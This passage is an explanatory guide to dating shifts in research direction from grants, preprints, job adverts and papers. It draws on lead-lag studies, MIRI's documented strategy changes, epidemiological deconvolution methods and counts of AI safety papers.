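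4. They shifted the papers by a whole number of years, τ, and calculated C(τ) = Σ p(y + τ) × g(y), where p and g are the standardised shares of papers and grants in year y. The shift with the highest total was their estimate of the lag.

At the best match, papers trailed grants by three years for neural networks, led them by two years for security and cryptography, and kept pace for mobile networks. Across all 150 topics, papers led grants in 49, trailed in 67 and kept pace in 34.

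Awards came before papers in only 45 percent of the topics. An award normally precedes the papers it pays for, but a field contains many projects, and researchers with other funding may already have published enough on the topic to attract the funder's interest. The order in the table is therefore a reasonable expectation for one project, but it can reverse for a field.

The lags for individual topics are much less certain than the overall split. There are only 18 yearly points, so a three-year shift leaves 15 pairs to compare. Suppose a topic's share rises in a straight line among both grants and papers, with papers three years behind. Once standardised, the two lines are identical, so the formula gives its highest total at a shift of zero and misses the lag. A lag can be detected only from bends and peaks, and a topic may have just one or two in 18 years.

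Shi and colleagues gave no margins of error, but the lags held up when they changed the number of topics. Journals publish slowly, so papers would probably have led in more topics if the data had come from preprints. Still, a fixed ranking of signals would be right only if the results for nearly all of the 49 topics in which papers led were wrong.

A follow-up, *LeadLag LDA* (2011), checked a simpler method based on word use against conference papers and journal articles, where the usual order is known. The method recovered that order. This is reassuring about large differences in timing, but it doesn't show that a two-year lag is accurate to within a year.

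Even an accurately measured lag doesn't show that one series caused the other. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Jointly Dynamic Topic Model for Recognition of Lead-lag Relationship*, found that two common terms from statistics journals became popular in Chinese graduation theses almost three years later. They warn that shifting and correlating two series cannot fully establish causation. Students may have copied the journals, or both may have responded to the same new kind of data and the theses took longer.

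### When preprints seem to trail journals

A fast signal can look slow if more people are starting to use it. *A Lead-Lag Analysis of the Topic Evolution Patterns for Preprints and Publications* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2015) compares 117,913 astrophysics preprints on arXiv with 166,191 papers in Web of Science, an index of mostly journal articles, from 1992 to 2011. It excludes preprints posted to arXiv after formal publication, so arXiv should have come first.

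They fitted a curve to the yearly count for each of 50 topics and took the year of fastest growth as the time when the topic became popular. They counted Web of Science as leading in 41 topics, including seven ties. This is probably because arXiv only began hosting astrophysics in 1992. As more astronomers adopted it, its counts kept growing quickly even in topics that had already peaked in journals.

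The same growth hid declines from anyone relying on arXiv as the faster source. Twenty topics were shrinking in Web of Science by the end of the period, but 12 of them were still growing on arXiv. In seven of the other eight, the decline began earlier in Web of Science.

Using each topic's share of the year's preprints would have helped, just as shares help correct for the growth in ICLR submissions. Shares are also useful for forum posts and fellowship projects when the forum or fellowship is growing.

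### A test of early warnings

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, tested whether a topic's early papers can show that it is about to surge. They used 80,814 papers accepted between 2017 and 2025 by NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, the language conference ACL and the vision conference CVPR. Their early-warning signature flags a topic that meets four conditions:

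- It first reached three papers a year within the past three years.
- Its yearly count grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- It has appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It now has between 5 and 300 papers a year.

They set these thresholds using data up to 2021, applied them to 223 topics in 2022, and then checked which topics at least tripled their 2022 count in any year from 2023 to 2025.

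| | Surged | Did not surge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 19 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 |

Of the 71 flagged topics, 19 surged, a *precision* of 27 percent. The signature flagged 19 of the 30 topics that surged, a *recall* of 63 percent. Of all 223 topics, 13.5 percent surged, which is the base rate.

A funder who looked closely at the 71 flagged topics would have found 19 of the 30 surges, compared with nine or ten if it had chosen 71 topics at random. The signature is therefore useful for drawing up a reading list, but it is a bad reason to move a team, because nearly three in four flagged topics did not surge. Unflagged topics weren't safe to ignore either, since about one in fourteen surged.

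Interpretability was one of the misses. Its count rose 4.4-fold, but the topic was too old to meet the first condition. The same condition could keep other old alignment topics from being flagged if they revive.

The test may also overstate how well the signature works. Khanbayov and Kurban chose their four conditions after looking at five past surges, including large language models and 3D Gaussian splatting, a way of rendering scenes. Both took off during the test period, so the choice of conditions was partly informed by the outcomes, although the thresholds were not. The definition of a surge is also easier to meet than it sounds, because the five conferences grew from 8,733 accepted papers in 2022 to 19,800 in 2025. A topic that kept the same share of papers would have grown 2.3-fold, and it needed to raise its share by only about a third to triple.

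In the 2025 data, the signature flagged 126 topics. One was mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside a neural network, which grew from 27 papers in 2024 to 100 in 2025. If the earlier hit rate holds, the topic has roughly a one in four chance of reaching 300 papers in a single year by 2028. The flag would precede that surge, but it came after the researchers behind the 100 papers had chosen the topic. All four conditions test for growth, so the signature can't predict a decline.

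### Why stopping is harder to see

A team that takes up a new topic eventually produces something that outsiders can find, such as a job advert or a first paper. When a team drops a topic, the main evidence is the absence of expected papers and adverts, which takes much longer to notice.

Suppose a group posts a paper on a topic every three months on average, at random times. If it stays equally active, the chance that it posts nothing for t months is e^(−t/3), which is 37 percent for three months, 14 percent for six and 5 percent for nine. As a rule of thumb, a gap becomes surprising once it lasts about three times as long as usual. Even then, an observer who follows twenty such groups should expect about one of them to post nothing in any given nine months by chance.

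The gap in publications also starts late. If the group's unfinished papers keep appearing for five months after the decision, an observer who looks for a nine-month gap has to wait until month fourteen. A job advert for the replacement work might have appeared in month two.

Evidence from biomedicine suggests that funding can also be slow to leave a declining field. Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2025), in *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse*, studied 28,504 subfields and found 4,480 whose citations had fallen exceptionally sharply over two years. In more than 80 percent of these, papers acknowledged new grants after the collapse, with a median of six such grants by the end of 2019. Papers can credit a grant years after its award, so some of these grants probably predate the collapse.

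New grants peaked about seven years before the collapse, on average. A fall in new awards would therefore have given early warning, whereas the awards often didn't stop until well after citations fell. This approach works better for whole fields, because a single group or small funder has too few awards for a gradual fall to be visible.

An exit is easier to see if observers follow the people involved. If the researchers who wrote a group's last papers on a technique start to publish on something else, their new papers are evidence of a move. This evidence isn't conclusive, because researchers can work on two subjects at once, but it usually appears sooner than a gap in publications long enough to suggest an exit.

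| | To detect a start | To detect an exit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watch first | New fellowship projects, new adverts, calls that name the topic | Plain statements, adverts edited to remove the technique, calls that drop the topic |
| Confirm with | A first preprint led by the team | The same people's work on another topic, missing follow-ups |
| Give little weight | One speculative forum post | Late papers from old projects, active grants, citations |

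A forum post can be strong evidence that researchers have stopped a project but weak evidence that they will start one. People often announce plans they never carry out, but they have less reason to say they have stopped something when they haven't.

### Speed against reliability

The earliest traces of a new topic are often too sparse to distinguish from chance. *BackTrend* (2026) searched for weak signals of later growth in several areas of machine learning. In trustworthy machine learning, automatic checks reduced 16,776 candidate topics to six, and expert review then removed all six. Each had appeared in only one or two papers in any year, with gaps of several years between appearances. A topic with yearly counts of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1 might be about to take off, but those counts are not evidence that it will.

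Very early grants may have a similar problem. Gracia looked at topics funded by Wellcome, a British medical charity. Of the topics first funded at least five years before the forecast date, 18 percent went on to grow fast, compared with 32 percent of those first funded less than two years before it. This is only a hint that the earliest grants more often go to topics that don't grow fast, because the margins of error overlap and the pattern disappeared when Gracia measured the timing of grants from the topic's first appearance in the literature.

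Early signals are more useful in combination. Suppose 10 percent of alignment teams take up a certain topic in a year. Of those teams, 80 percent post about it on a forum first, but so do 20 percent of the teams that never take it up. A team that posts then has a 31 percent chance of taking up the topic, up from 10 percent. Suppose also that half of the teams that take up the topic advertise a relevant job, compared with 5 percent of the others. If the advert and the post are independent, seeing both raises the chance to 82 percent. Waiting for the advert may take a month or two longer, but it is still far quicker than waiting for a paper.

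The two signals often won't be independent. One enthusiastic manager might write both the post and the job advert, and a funder's call might prompt a dozen teams to post about a topic they will drop if they don't get the grant. A second signal adds the most evidence when it required a commitment from someone else, such as a funder paying for the project or a researcher leaving another job to join it.

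## Bracketing one organisation's decision between two dates

A small alignment group may post four papers and hire one person in a year. That is too little for a statistical estimate of when it changed direction, but it can be enough to show that the decision came after one date and before another. Bracketing a decision in this way takes five steps:

1. Write down which decision needs a date, for example "to start no more projects on the old agenda".
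2. List every dated trace of the group's work, and next to each one the act that produced it.
3. Decide what each act implies. People who commit new effort to the old agenda have probably not decided to drop it, so the decision came later. People who commit effort only to a replacement have probably decided already. Many acts would make sense either way and imply nothing.
4. Correct the dates. A trace of the new agenda took some minimum time to prepare, so subtract that time. For a trace of the old agenda, go back to the day the group committed itself.
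5. Take the latest date that the decision must follow and the earliest date that it must precede.

Suppose a laboratory leaves the following traces.

| Trace | Date | What it implies about the decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blog post promising a follow-up on the old agenda | 12 November 2025 | After 12 November |
| Hire for the old agenda | 20 January 2026 | After 20 January |
| Fellowship call listing only new topics | 1 March | By 15 February, since the call took at least two weeks to prepare |
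| Web page describing the new agenda | 10 April | By 9 April |
| Paper on the old agenda submitted to a conference | 6 May | Nothing |

The decision fell between 20 January and 15 February, a 26-day interval. The May paper is consistent with these dates because it may belong to the wind-down.

The preparation time has to be a minimum, because this laboratory may have been quicker than most. If such calls typically take six weeks, subtracting six would put the decision before 18 January, two days before the hire it is supposed to follow.

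### When one trace is wrong

Suppose the observer then learns that the laboratory approved the hire and made the offer in October, but the candidate did not sign until January. The laboratory could have changed its mind in December and still honoured the offer. The hire is therefore no longer evidence that the laboratory was committed in January, and the latest evidence of commitment is the blog post. The interval grows to 95 days, from 12 November to 15 February.

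If a rival group published a damaging result on 10 January, the narrow interval would imply that the decision came after it, but under the corrected interval the decision could have come before or after.

Only two traces set the interval, and they are more likely than the others to be misread, because a wrongly dated trace often gives the tightest limit. Adding traces can narrow the interval but never widen it, so a long list with a few mistakes will look more precise than a short, correct one. A simple check is to leave out each of the two deciding traces in turn. Without the hire, the interval grows from 26 days to 95. Without the fellowship call, it grows to 79 days, from 20 January to 9 April. If the chances of error are independent, an observer who is 90 percent sure of each trace should be only 81 percent sure of the 26-day interval.

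Sometimes the dates contradict each other because the group made a new commitment to the old agenda after the first apparent sign of dropping it. Either the observer has misread a piece of evidence, or the group made no single decision, for instance because two managers disagreed and each kept hiring.

### MIRI's changes of direction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has changed course several times and has written unusually openly about doing so. Posts by the institute and its staff give these intervals for five decisions.

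| Decision | After | Before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Begin new research directions | August 2016 | 21 March 2017 |
| Keep most results private by default | 30 April 2017 | 22 November 2018 |
| Scale back the new directions | March 2020 | 7 December 2020 |
| Put communication and policy first | March 2023 | October 2023 |
| Part with the Agent Foundations team | January 2024 | 14 June 2024 |

According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), the organisation's previous strategy update, in August 2016, prioritised two research agendas. By 30 April 2017, MIRI planned to spend the year on new, exploratory directions. The same post includes a forecast from 21 March, in which Nate Soares expected fewer new public results that year, partly because of how many hours researchers were putting into each area. He had therefore probably settled on the shift between August 2016 and 21 March 2017.

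The privacy policy is harder to date. On 22 November 2018, Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 Update* that MIRI had "recently decided" to keep most results internal unless it explicitly chose to release them. Six days later, MIRI wrote in *2017 in Review* (2018) that it had been "increasingly adopting" such a policy since early 2017. Both accounts can be true, because in April 2017 MIRI planned privacy only for its exploratory work, with a review that autumn, and made privacy the default at some later point. An explanation of why MIRI published less should therefore start from early 2017 rather than from the November 2018 announcement.

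For the 2020 decision, the last clear sign of commitment is a fundraiser that MIRI (2019) opened on 2 December 2019 to keep enlarging its research team. It had added eight research staff in two years, and a ninth was due to start in February 2020. MIRI had arranged that hire by December, so the February start is not evidence that its leaders were still committed then.

MIRI announced the change on 21 December 2020. Staff were already leaving or moving to other work, which must have taken at least two weeks to arrange, so the decision came before 7 December. These documents leave an interval of about a year. MIRI linked the change to its pandemic working arrangements, which began in March, and this shortens the interval by about three months.

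Recruitment would have been a poor guide that year. In a forum post, *Is MIRI actually hiring and does Buck Shlegeris still work*, an applicant says Shlegeris, who was handling the application, told them that MIRI had stopped hiring because of the pandemic. The applicant later learned that Shlegeris had left in 2020, applied again, and got an automated reply in his name linking to the same entrance quiz. The hiring freeze looked like a change in research but had another stated cause, and the automated reply made recruitment look active when it may not have been.

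A later explanation can help to date a decision, as with MIRI's in 2023. MIRI published no strategy update between December 2020 and October 2023, when it announced that technical research was no longer its top priority, so its updates alone leave a gap of nearly three years. Its newsletter had also stopped in July 2022 and returned only with MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). But in January 2024 MIRI explained that it had been encouraged by the public response to a podcast interview with its cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky in February 2023 and a magazine article he wrote in March. If that response helped to change its strategy, the decision came after March.

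MIRI admitted that the news in its October announcement was "somewhat overdue". It had tried out a new chief executive in February and made the appointment official in June. It had also already hired the communications manager who wrote the post, so the decision to expand its communications work was probably at least several weeks old.

MIRI's Agent Foundations team, which studied the mathematics of how idealised agents reason and make decisions, outlasted both changes. In January 2024 MIRI still planned to continue its alignment research and expand the research team. On 14 June, MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations researchers would leave at the end of the month, after senior leaders had considered alternatives such as making them an independent group under MIRI's financial sponsorship. Demski (2024), who was on the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the decision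 process, and later the search for grants and jobs, took up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He had just lost his job and had little reason to make the process look more careful than it was. An interval narrower than January to June would probably be misleading, because the decision itself seems to have taken months.

### How far to trust later statements

Statements by the people who made a decision are often the best evidence, because nobody else was present, but they tend to become simpler with time. In December 2024, MIRI wrote that it had begun to scale back alignment research in "late 2020 and 2021" and to turn towards public awareness and governance in 2023. A year later, MIRI (2025) told potential donors that from 2000 until about 2022 its main focus had been technical research on safe AI.

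MIRI's later one-sentence summary, written for a fundraising page, doesn't match the history it gave in January 2024. According to that history, MIRI set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, turned to alignment around 2003, and concentrated on building communities from about 2006 to 2012. There's no reason to suspect bad faith, but the summary isn't precise enough to date anything. The end date is also unclear because MIRI never completely stopped alignment research, and in December 2025 it was still supporting a small amount in-house.

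Hindsight can also make a tentative step look like a firm decision. In 2024 MIRI described 2017 as the year it shifted its primary focus to the new directions. But in April 2017 it had called them "very preliminary and exploratory" and planned to reassess them in the autumn. That December it was still "starting to explore" them (MIRI, 2017), though it had by then hired the first members of a new engineering team, as it reported in its newsletter (MIRI, 2017). The hires are the better sign that the experiment had become a commitment. Soares later traced a predecessor of the work to about 2015, when his colleague Benya Fallenstein began it, but that dates the origin of the idea rather than a decision by the organisation.

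The timing of a statement may have little to do with the decision it describes. Soares published his long account of the new directions, which also invited engineers to apply for jobs, on 22 November 2018. Four days later, just before a day of charitable giving, MIRI opened its annual fundraiser in its *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018). MIRI had also held back its review of 2017 until that week, partly so that the review could cite Soares's account. Late November 2018 therefore mostly marks a publicity campaign rather than a turning point in MIRI's research.

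MIRI's incentives were different in December 2020, when it admitted a failure and held no winter fundraiser. It had little to gain from inventing the failure, so the substance of its statement deserves more trust than the optimism of 2018, when Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". The 2018 remark is still useful because it shows what he was willing to predict before he knew the outcome.

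The best check on a later account is a document written at the time for another purpose, such as a budget, a forecast, a meeting agenda or an archived job page. If a director remembers dropping a method in the spring, but a June budget includes money for two more people to work on it, the director may be remembering the first doubts. Asking several people separately also helps, as does asking about particular weeks ("What were you working on when the conference reviews came back?") before asking when the team changed direction. Two colleagues who give the same date may only be repeating the same announcement.

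### What MIRI's papers would have suggested

MIRI lists its articles by year, mostly according to when they first appeared.

| Year | Articles |
| --- | --- |
| 2016 | 12 |
| 2017 | 7 |
| 2018 | 2 |
| 2019 | 3 |
| 2020–21 | 3 |
| 2022–23 | 0 |
| 2024 | 3 |
| 2025 | 4 |

Around 2017, MIRI was hiring researchers quickly but had stopped publishing most of their work, so an observer with only this list would probably conclude that it had given up most of its research. Its spending rose from just under $2.1 million in 2017 to at least $5.4 million a year from 2019 to 2023.

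The 2020 decision does not show in the list, which has three articles from 2019 and three from 2020 and 2021 combined. Spending over the same five years peaked in 2020 and did not reach its lowest point until 2022.

Journal dates would be even more misleading. Soares and a co-author finished the first version of "Cheating Death in Damascus", a paper on decision theory, by 18 March 2017. MIRI dates the version edited for a journal to 25 November 2019, and the journal printed it in 2020. Another paper first appeared in 2016 and also has a 2020 journal date. Moving both papers to 2020 would raise the 2020–21 total from three to five and suggest a modest revival just as MIRI was cutting back. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), which repeated the news that it was scaling back, also included a belated announcement of a 2019 journal paper whose first version dated from 2016.

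The list is more useful for dating MIRI's turn to policy than for dating its 2017 research directions, because the governance researchers publish their main work, while the researchers on the 2017 directions mostly kept theirs private. All seven articles from 2024 and 2025 deal with AI governance or closely related questions. Allowing up to a year for hiring and research would put the change in 2023 or early 2024.

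## Estimating when a whole field changed direction

MIRI's staff wrote enough about their plans for an observer to set earliest and latest dates for its decisions. A field contains dozens of groups, most of which never announce a change of direction, but together they may publish hundreds of papers a quarter. An observer can work out how different shifts in new projects would affect what the groups publish, then check which shifts fit the papers that actually appeared.

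### From new projects to papers

Suppose a field starts the same number of projects every quarter and all of them end in a paper. Let s(t) be an agenda's share of the projects that start in quarter t, and let w(k) be the share of projects whose paper appears k quarters after the start. The agenda's share of the papers in quarter t is then

p(t) = Σ w(k) × s(t − k),

summed over all lags k. This is an average of the agenda's share of new projects in earlier quarters, weighted by how many papers take that long.

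In the example used from here on, 10 percent of papers appear one quarter after their project starts, 30 percent after two quarters, 30 percent after three, 20 percent after four and 10 percent after five. The agenda's share of new projects falls from 40 to 10 percent in quarter 0.

| Quarter | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of new projects (%) | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
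| Share of papers (%) | 40 | 40 | 37 | 28 | 19 | 13 | 10 |

In quarter 2, for instance, 40 percent of the papers come from projects that started after the shift and 60 percent from older ones, so the share is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 40 = 28 percent. Researchers changed direction within one quarter, but the change takes five quarters to appear fully in the papers.

The number of papers responds even more slowly when the field is growing. If the number of projects started in the field doubles every year, with 100 in quarter 0, the agenda yields 24.7 papers in quarter 0 and 26.3 in quarter 1, so its count is still rising after researchers have turned away from it. The count then falls to 22.3, 17.5, 14.9 and 14.7 over the next four quarters before it starts to grow again. By quarter 8 it is back to 24.7, because the field is four times as large and the agenda has a quarter of its old share. Comparing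 only quarters 0 and 8 would therefore miss the change.

The share falls slightly faster in this growing field, to 36, 26, 17, 12 and 10 percent in quarters 1 to 5, because more of the papers come from recent projects. The formula above does not include this effect. If growth is fast, the formula should also weight each quarter's share of new projects by the number of projects that started in that quarter.

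### Sudden or gradual

Suppose instead that the agenda's share of new projects falls in three steps, to 30 percent in quarter −1, 20 percent in quarter 0 and 10 percent in quarter 1.

| Share of papers (%) in quarter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sudden fall | 40 | 37 | 28 | 19 | 13 | 10 |
| Gradual fall | 39 | 35 | 28 | 20 | 14 | 11 |

With 200 papers a quarter, each share has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 3 percentage points, while the two series never differ by more than 2 points. An observer who knew that one of these two histories was true and picked the better fit would be right only about 69 percent of the time. Reaching 95 percent would take roughly 2,300 papers a quarter.

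The difference matters if someone published a damaging result at the start of quarter 0. In the first history, researchers turned away just after the result appeared, but in the second, a third of the fall had already happened by then.

The middle of the shift is much easier to estimate than its length. The same observer could distinguish between two sudden falls a quarter apart about 99 percent of the time, and between a sudden fall and one spread over five quarters about 89 percent of the time. All these figures assume the observer knows the lags exactly. If the true average lag is a quarter longer than the observer thinks, the estimated date will be about a quarter too late, however many papers there are.

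### Looking for a break

*Changepoint detection* means searching a series for the date when its level or slope changed. The simplest version splits the series at every possible date, averages each side, and keeps the date with the smallest total squared error around those averages. This method puts the break at quarter 3 for both the sudden and the gradual fall when applied to the published shares above, with a few quarters of constant share added at each end.

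The papers changed in quarter 3. The average lag is 2.9 quarters, so subtracting it gives quarter 0, which is the correct date for the sudden fall and for the midpoint of the gradual one. But this method produces a date for any series, including one that declines steadily for years. An observer should at least check that a single break fits clearly better than a straight line.

The result also depends on when the model allows a change to happen. In a study of the first wave of COVID-19, Flaxman and colleagues estimated transmission from deaths, using a model in which the transmission rate could change only when a government announced new measures. *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (Wood, 2020) refitted that model to UK data but let the rate vary smoothly at any time. In the refitted model, fatal infections were already declining before the full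 lockdown of 24 March 2020. Wood got the same answer from a separate model with fewer assumptions about how epidemics work.

A model of a research field could make the same error. If it allows a change only in months when someone published a damaging result, it will attribute any change to one of those results.

### Subtracting a typical lag

An observer can move the whole published series back by the average lag, here three quarters after rounding, instead of looking for a break. They can also draw a random lag for each paper from the known distribution and subtract it from the paper's date. This second method does worse, even though it allows for variation in the lag.

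| Quarter | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True share of new projects (%) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Papers moved back three quarters (%) | 40 | 40 | 37 | 28 | 19 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| Random lag subtracted from each paper (%) | 40 | 38 | 35 | 29 | 21 | 15 | 12 | 10 |

Both methods make researchers appear to turn away before quarter 0. The variation in lags spreads one sudden change over five quarters of papers. Moving the series back doesn't remove that spread, and subtracting random lags widens it.

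Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020), in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, found the same ranking in simulated epidemics. Deconvolution recovered the peaks and valleys of infections best, moving the series back came second, and subtracting random lags came last. The errors grew as delays became more variable. They consider moving the series back tolerable if delays are short, fairly uniform and accurately known. Research lags are rarely any of these, so this method can give a rough date but can't reliably show whether a field shifted before or after a particular paper.

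### Working back to the projects

To deconvolve the published shares, an observer solves the lag formula for s, the share of new projects. Epidemiologists used the same kind of equation for HIV. An untreated person typically has no symptoms for 8 to 11 years, so AIDS diagnoses in one year reflect infections from many earlier years. *Modeling methods for estimating HIV incidence* (Sun, Nishiura and Xiao, 2020) describes a version in which the expected number of AIDS diagnoses in a period is the sum, over all earlier periods, of the infections in each one times the probability of that delay between infection and diagnosis. Back-calculation finds the infections that best explain the diagnoses. It also estimates how many infected people are still undiagnosed, much as an observer of research might estimate how many projects are still unpublished.

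Very different histories can produce the same published series. Suppose the agenda's share of new projects alternates between 40 and 10 percent every quarter. With the lags in the example, exactly half the papers appear after an odd number of quarters and half after an even number, so the published share is always 25 percent. It would also be 25 percent if the share of new projects had stayed at 25 percent throughout, so no amount of data on papers could separate the two histories. Wood faced a similar ambiguity with deaths, where many infection curves that jump up and down from day to day fit the data.

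Small errors also grow when someone solves the formula exactly. Only 10 percent of papers appear after one quarter, so calculating the newest share of projects means dividing by 0.1, which turns an error of 1 percentage point into 10. The next estimate then compensates for that error, and so on. If the published share in quarter 1 were 38 percent instead of 37, the estimates for quarters 0 to 3 would be 20, −20, 70 and −100 percent, although the true share is 10 percent in every quarter. With 200 papers, the standard error is three times as large as that one-point error.

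One remedy is to stop before the fit is perfect. Goldstein, Dushoff and colleagues (2009), in *Reconstructing influenza incidence by deconvolution of daily mortality time series*, estimated when people in Philadelphia caught influenza in 1918. They proceeded as follows:

1. They moved the curve of daily deaths back by nine days and took this as a first guess at infections.
2. They calculated how many deaths that guess would produce each day.
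3. They raised the guess for days whose infections would have led to deaths on dates with more deaths than predicted, and lowered it for days where the opposite was true.
4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 until the gaps between predicted and actual deaths were no larger than chance would produce.

This took six rounds for Philadelphia and four for New York State. More rounds would have improved the fit, but mostly by matching random variation in the deaths.

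Infections in Philadelphia peaked around 1 or 2 October, just before the city's closures took effect on 4 October. Between 26 September and 3 October, the average number of people each infected person passed the disease to per day fell by more than half. Goldstein and colleagues estimated that at most 16 percent of the people who could still catch the disease did so that week, far too few to explain the fall. They concluded that people had probably changed their behaviour before the city acted.

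The fall seemed to begin on 27 September, the day before a parade that many people blame for spreading the disease. But in simulations, the method ended the growth period about two days too early. An error of that size could reverse the order of the slowdown and the parade, but not that of the slowdown and the closures. Someone using deconvolution on research papers should likewise check whether the gap between two events is larger than the method's usual error.

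Goldstein and colleagues advise using the method only when counts reach into the hundreds, as deaths in a large city's epidemic can. An alignment agenda with 20 papers a quarter falls below that threshold.

*Smoothing* is the more common remedy. Jahja, Chin and Tibshirani (2021), in *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections*, chose the infection curve that minimised the squared error in reported cases plus a penalty for roughness. The penalty rules out the wild swings in the example above, because a curve that jumps every day is chosen only if it fits much better than a smooth one. To set the strength of the penalty, they hid every third day of the estimated curve, filled the gaps from the neighbouring days and checked how well the result predicted reported cases.

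Smoothing can distort the date of a change. A penalty strong enough to remove noise also tends to turn a sudden fall into a slope that begins too early. The smoothed curve therefore can't show whether a field changed suddenly, because its steepness depends partly on the penalty.

For a research field, it is usually better to work forwards from possible histories to the papers each would produce. The observer lists plausible histories, such as a sudden fall in any one quarter or a fall spread over three or five, runs each through the lag formula, and keeps those that differ from the actual papers by no more than chance could explain. This avoids dividing by small numbers and gives a range of dates instead of one curve that looks more certain than it is. The range still depends on the lags, so the observer should repeat the exercise with shorter and longer ones.

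### The newest quarters

Right truncation makes almost any recent activity appear to be collapsing. Suppose a field starts 100 projects every quarter, and at the end of quarter 5 an observer groups the published ones by the quarter they started.

| Projects started in | Papers out so far | Share normally out by then | Corrected number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quarter 0 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Quarter 1 | 90 | 90% | 100 |
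| Quarter 2 | 70 | 70% | 100 |
| Quarter 3 | 40 | 40% | 100 |
| Quarter 4 | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| Quarter 5 | 0 | 0% | Unknown |

The correction divides the number of papers published so far by the share that would normally be out by now. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* calls the same problem completing a "reporting triangle". Old dates have a full row of later reports and each newer date has one fewer, so the statistician has to estimate the missing entries.

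The correction removes the bias, but the estimates are still uncertain. The ten papers from quarter 4 could easily have been seven or thirteen by chance, which would give an estimate of 70 or 130 projects. Quarter 5 has no papers, so the correction can't produce an estimate for it. Gostic and colleagues suggest dropping or flagging the last few dates as the simplest solution, and for a small field this is probably also the best one.

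Truncation distorts an agenda's share of new projects unless its papers take as long to come out as everyone else's. Suppose 40 of the 100 projects started each quarter belong to a slow, theoretical agenda. Two quarters after they start, 20 percent of the agenda's projects have produced papers, compared with 40 percent of the others. That makes 8 papers out of 32, so the agenda appears to have fallen from 40 to 25 percent of new projects even though its share hasn't changed.

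The estimated lags can also be too short, because an observer who collects them today will miss projects that are still running. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites an early estimate of 3.49 days between COVID-19 infection and symptoms, which rose to 4.69 after correction. In a fast-growing epidemic with long delays, the uncorrected average can be up to 50 percent too low.

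Charniga and colleagues recommend grouping cases by when they began and following them forwards. An observer of alignment research could take everyone who started a fellowship in the same month and record when, if ever, each project produced a preprint. With the lags in the example, following the group takes at least five quarters. Looking back from this quarter's papers is quicker but over-represents short lags when a field is growing. If project starts double every year, the average lag of the papers in one quarter is 2.7 quarters instead of 2.9. Truncation is usually a bigger problem than this small bias.

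The latest estimates are unstable even when the lag distribution is correct. Jahja and colleagues made their smoothing penalty stronger towards the present and forced the end of the curve to be a straight line. Both changes reduced the error, and together they worked best. For the last ten days they also used five other indicators, including medical claims and Google searches for loss of smell. For a research field, the equivalent indicators would be fellowship projects and job adverts, which can change before any papers do.

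Tests on a related problem suggest that smoothed deconvolution is more accurate than simpler methods even at the end of a series. *Estimating Time-Varying Epidemic Severity Rates with Adaptive Deconvolution* (2025) used simulated deaths to compare ways of estimating the share of hospital patients who die. All the methods became less accurate in real time, but the errors from deconvolution were still 24 to 29 percent smaller than those from dividing deaths by admissions a fixed number of days earlier. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026) puts the improvement at 55 percent. Both studies had far more data than a research field provides, and they estimated severity, not the date of a change.

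### Counts and shares in published safety research

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They mainly studied whether safety research deals with racial harm, but they also tracked subjects within safety. Multiplying each subject's share by the yearly total gives the number of papers on that subject each year.

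| | 2020 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Interpretability, share of safety papers | 55.9% | 32.5% |
| Interpretability, number of papers | 19 | 417 |
| Interpretability, share of all papers | 0.27% | 2.1% |
| Agent foundations, share of safety papers | 17.6% | 0.6% |
| Agent foundations, number of papers | 6 | 8 |
| Agent foundations, share of all papers | 0.09% | 0.04% |

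The number of interpretability papers grew 22-fold and their share of all accepted papers grew almost eightfold, while their share of safety papers fell by more than a third. Many more researchers were working on the subject, but someone who saw only its share of safety papers might think they were abandoning it.

Silva and Oduro write that agent foundations "almost disappeared", which is true only of its share of safety papers. The number of papers rose from six to eight a year, while the rest of safety research grew much faster. Eight papers a year are too few to date a change of direction. For example, nobody could detect from these figures that MIRI parted with its Agent Foundations team in June 2024, especially as the study leaves out workshops and preprints.

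The 2020 shares are imprecise because they are based on 34 papers. Interpretability accounted for 19 of them, which gives its share a 95 percent confidence interval of about 39 to 71 percent. The share therefore probably fell by 2025, but by an uncertain amount. Silva and Oduro mark shares as unstable for any year with fewer than 50 safety papers.

The definition of safety matters at least as much. Silva and Oduro compared their classification with an earlier one by Roytburg and Miller, who counted robustness and similar work as safety. Silva and Oduro's first screening classified only 27 percent of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety the same way. A broader definition would change the total and therefore every subject's share of it.

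Silva and Oduro attribute the change in the mix to safety research moving towards large language models. Work on attacking, defending and constraining models, including red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), grew as companies released chatbots. This explanation fits the counts, since interpretability also grew, but more slowly. The counts can't rule out that some researchers left interpretability and others replaced them. Checking that would require following individual authors.

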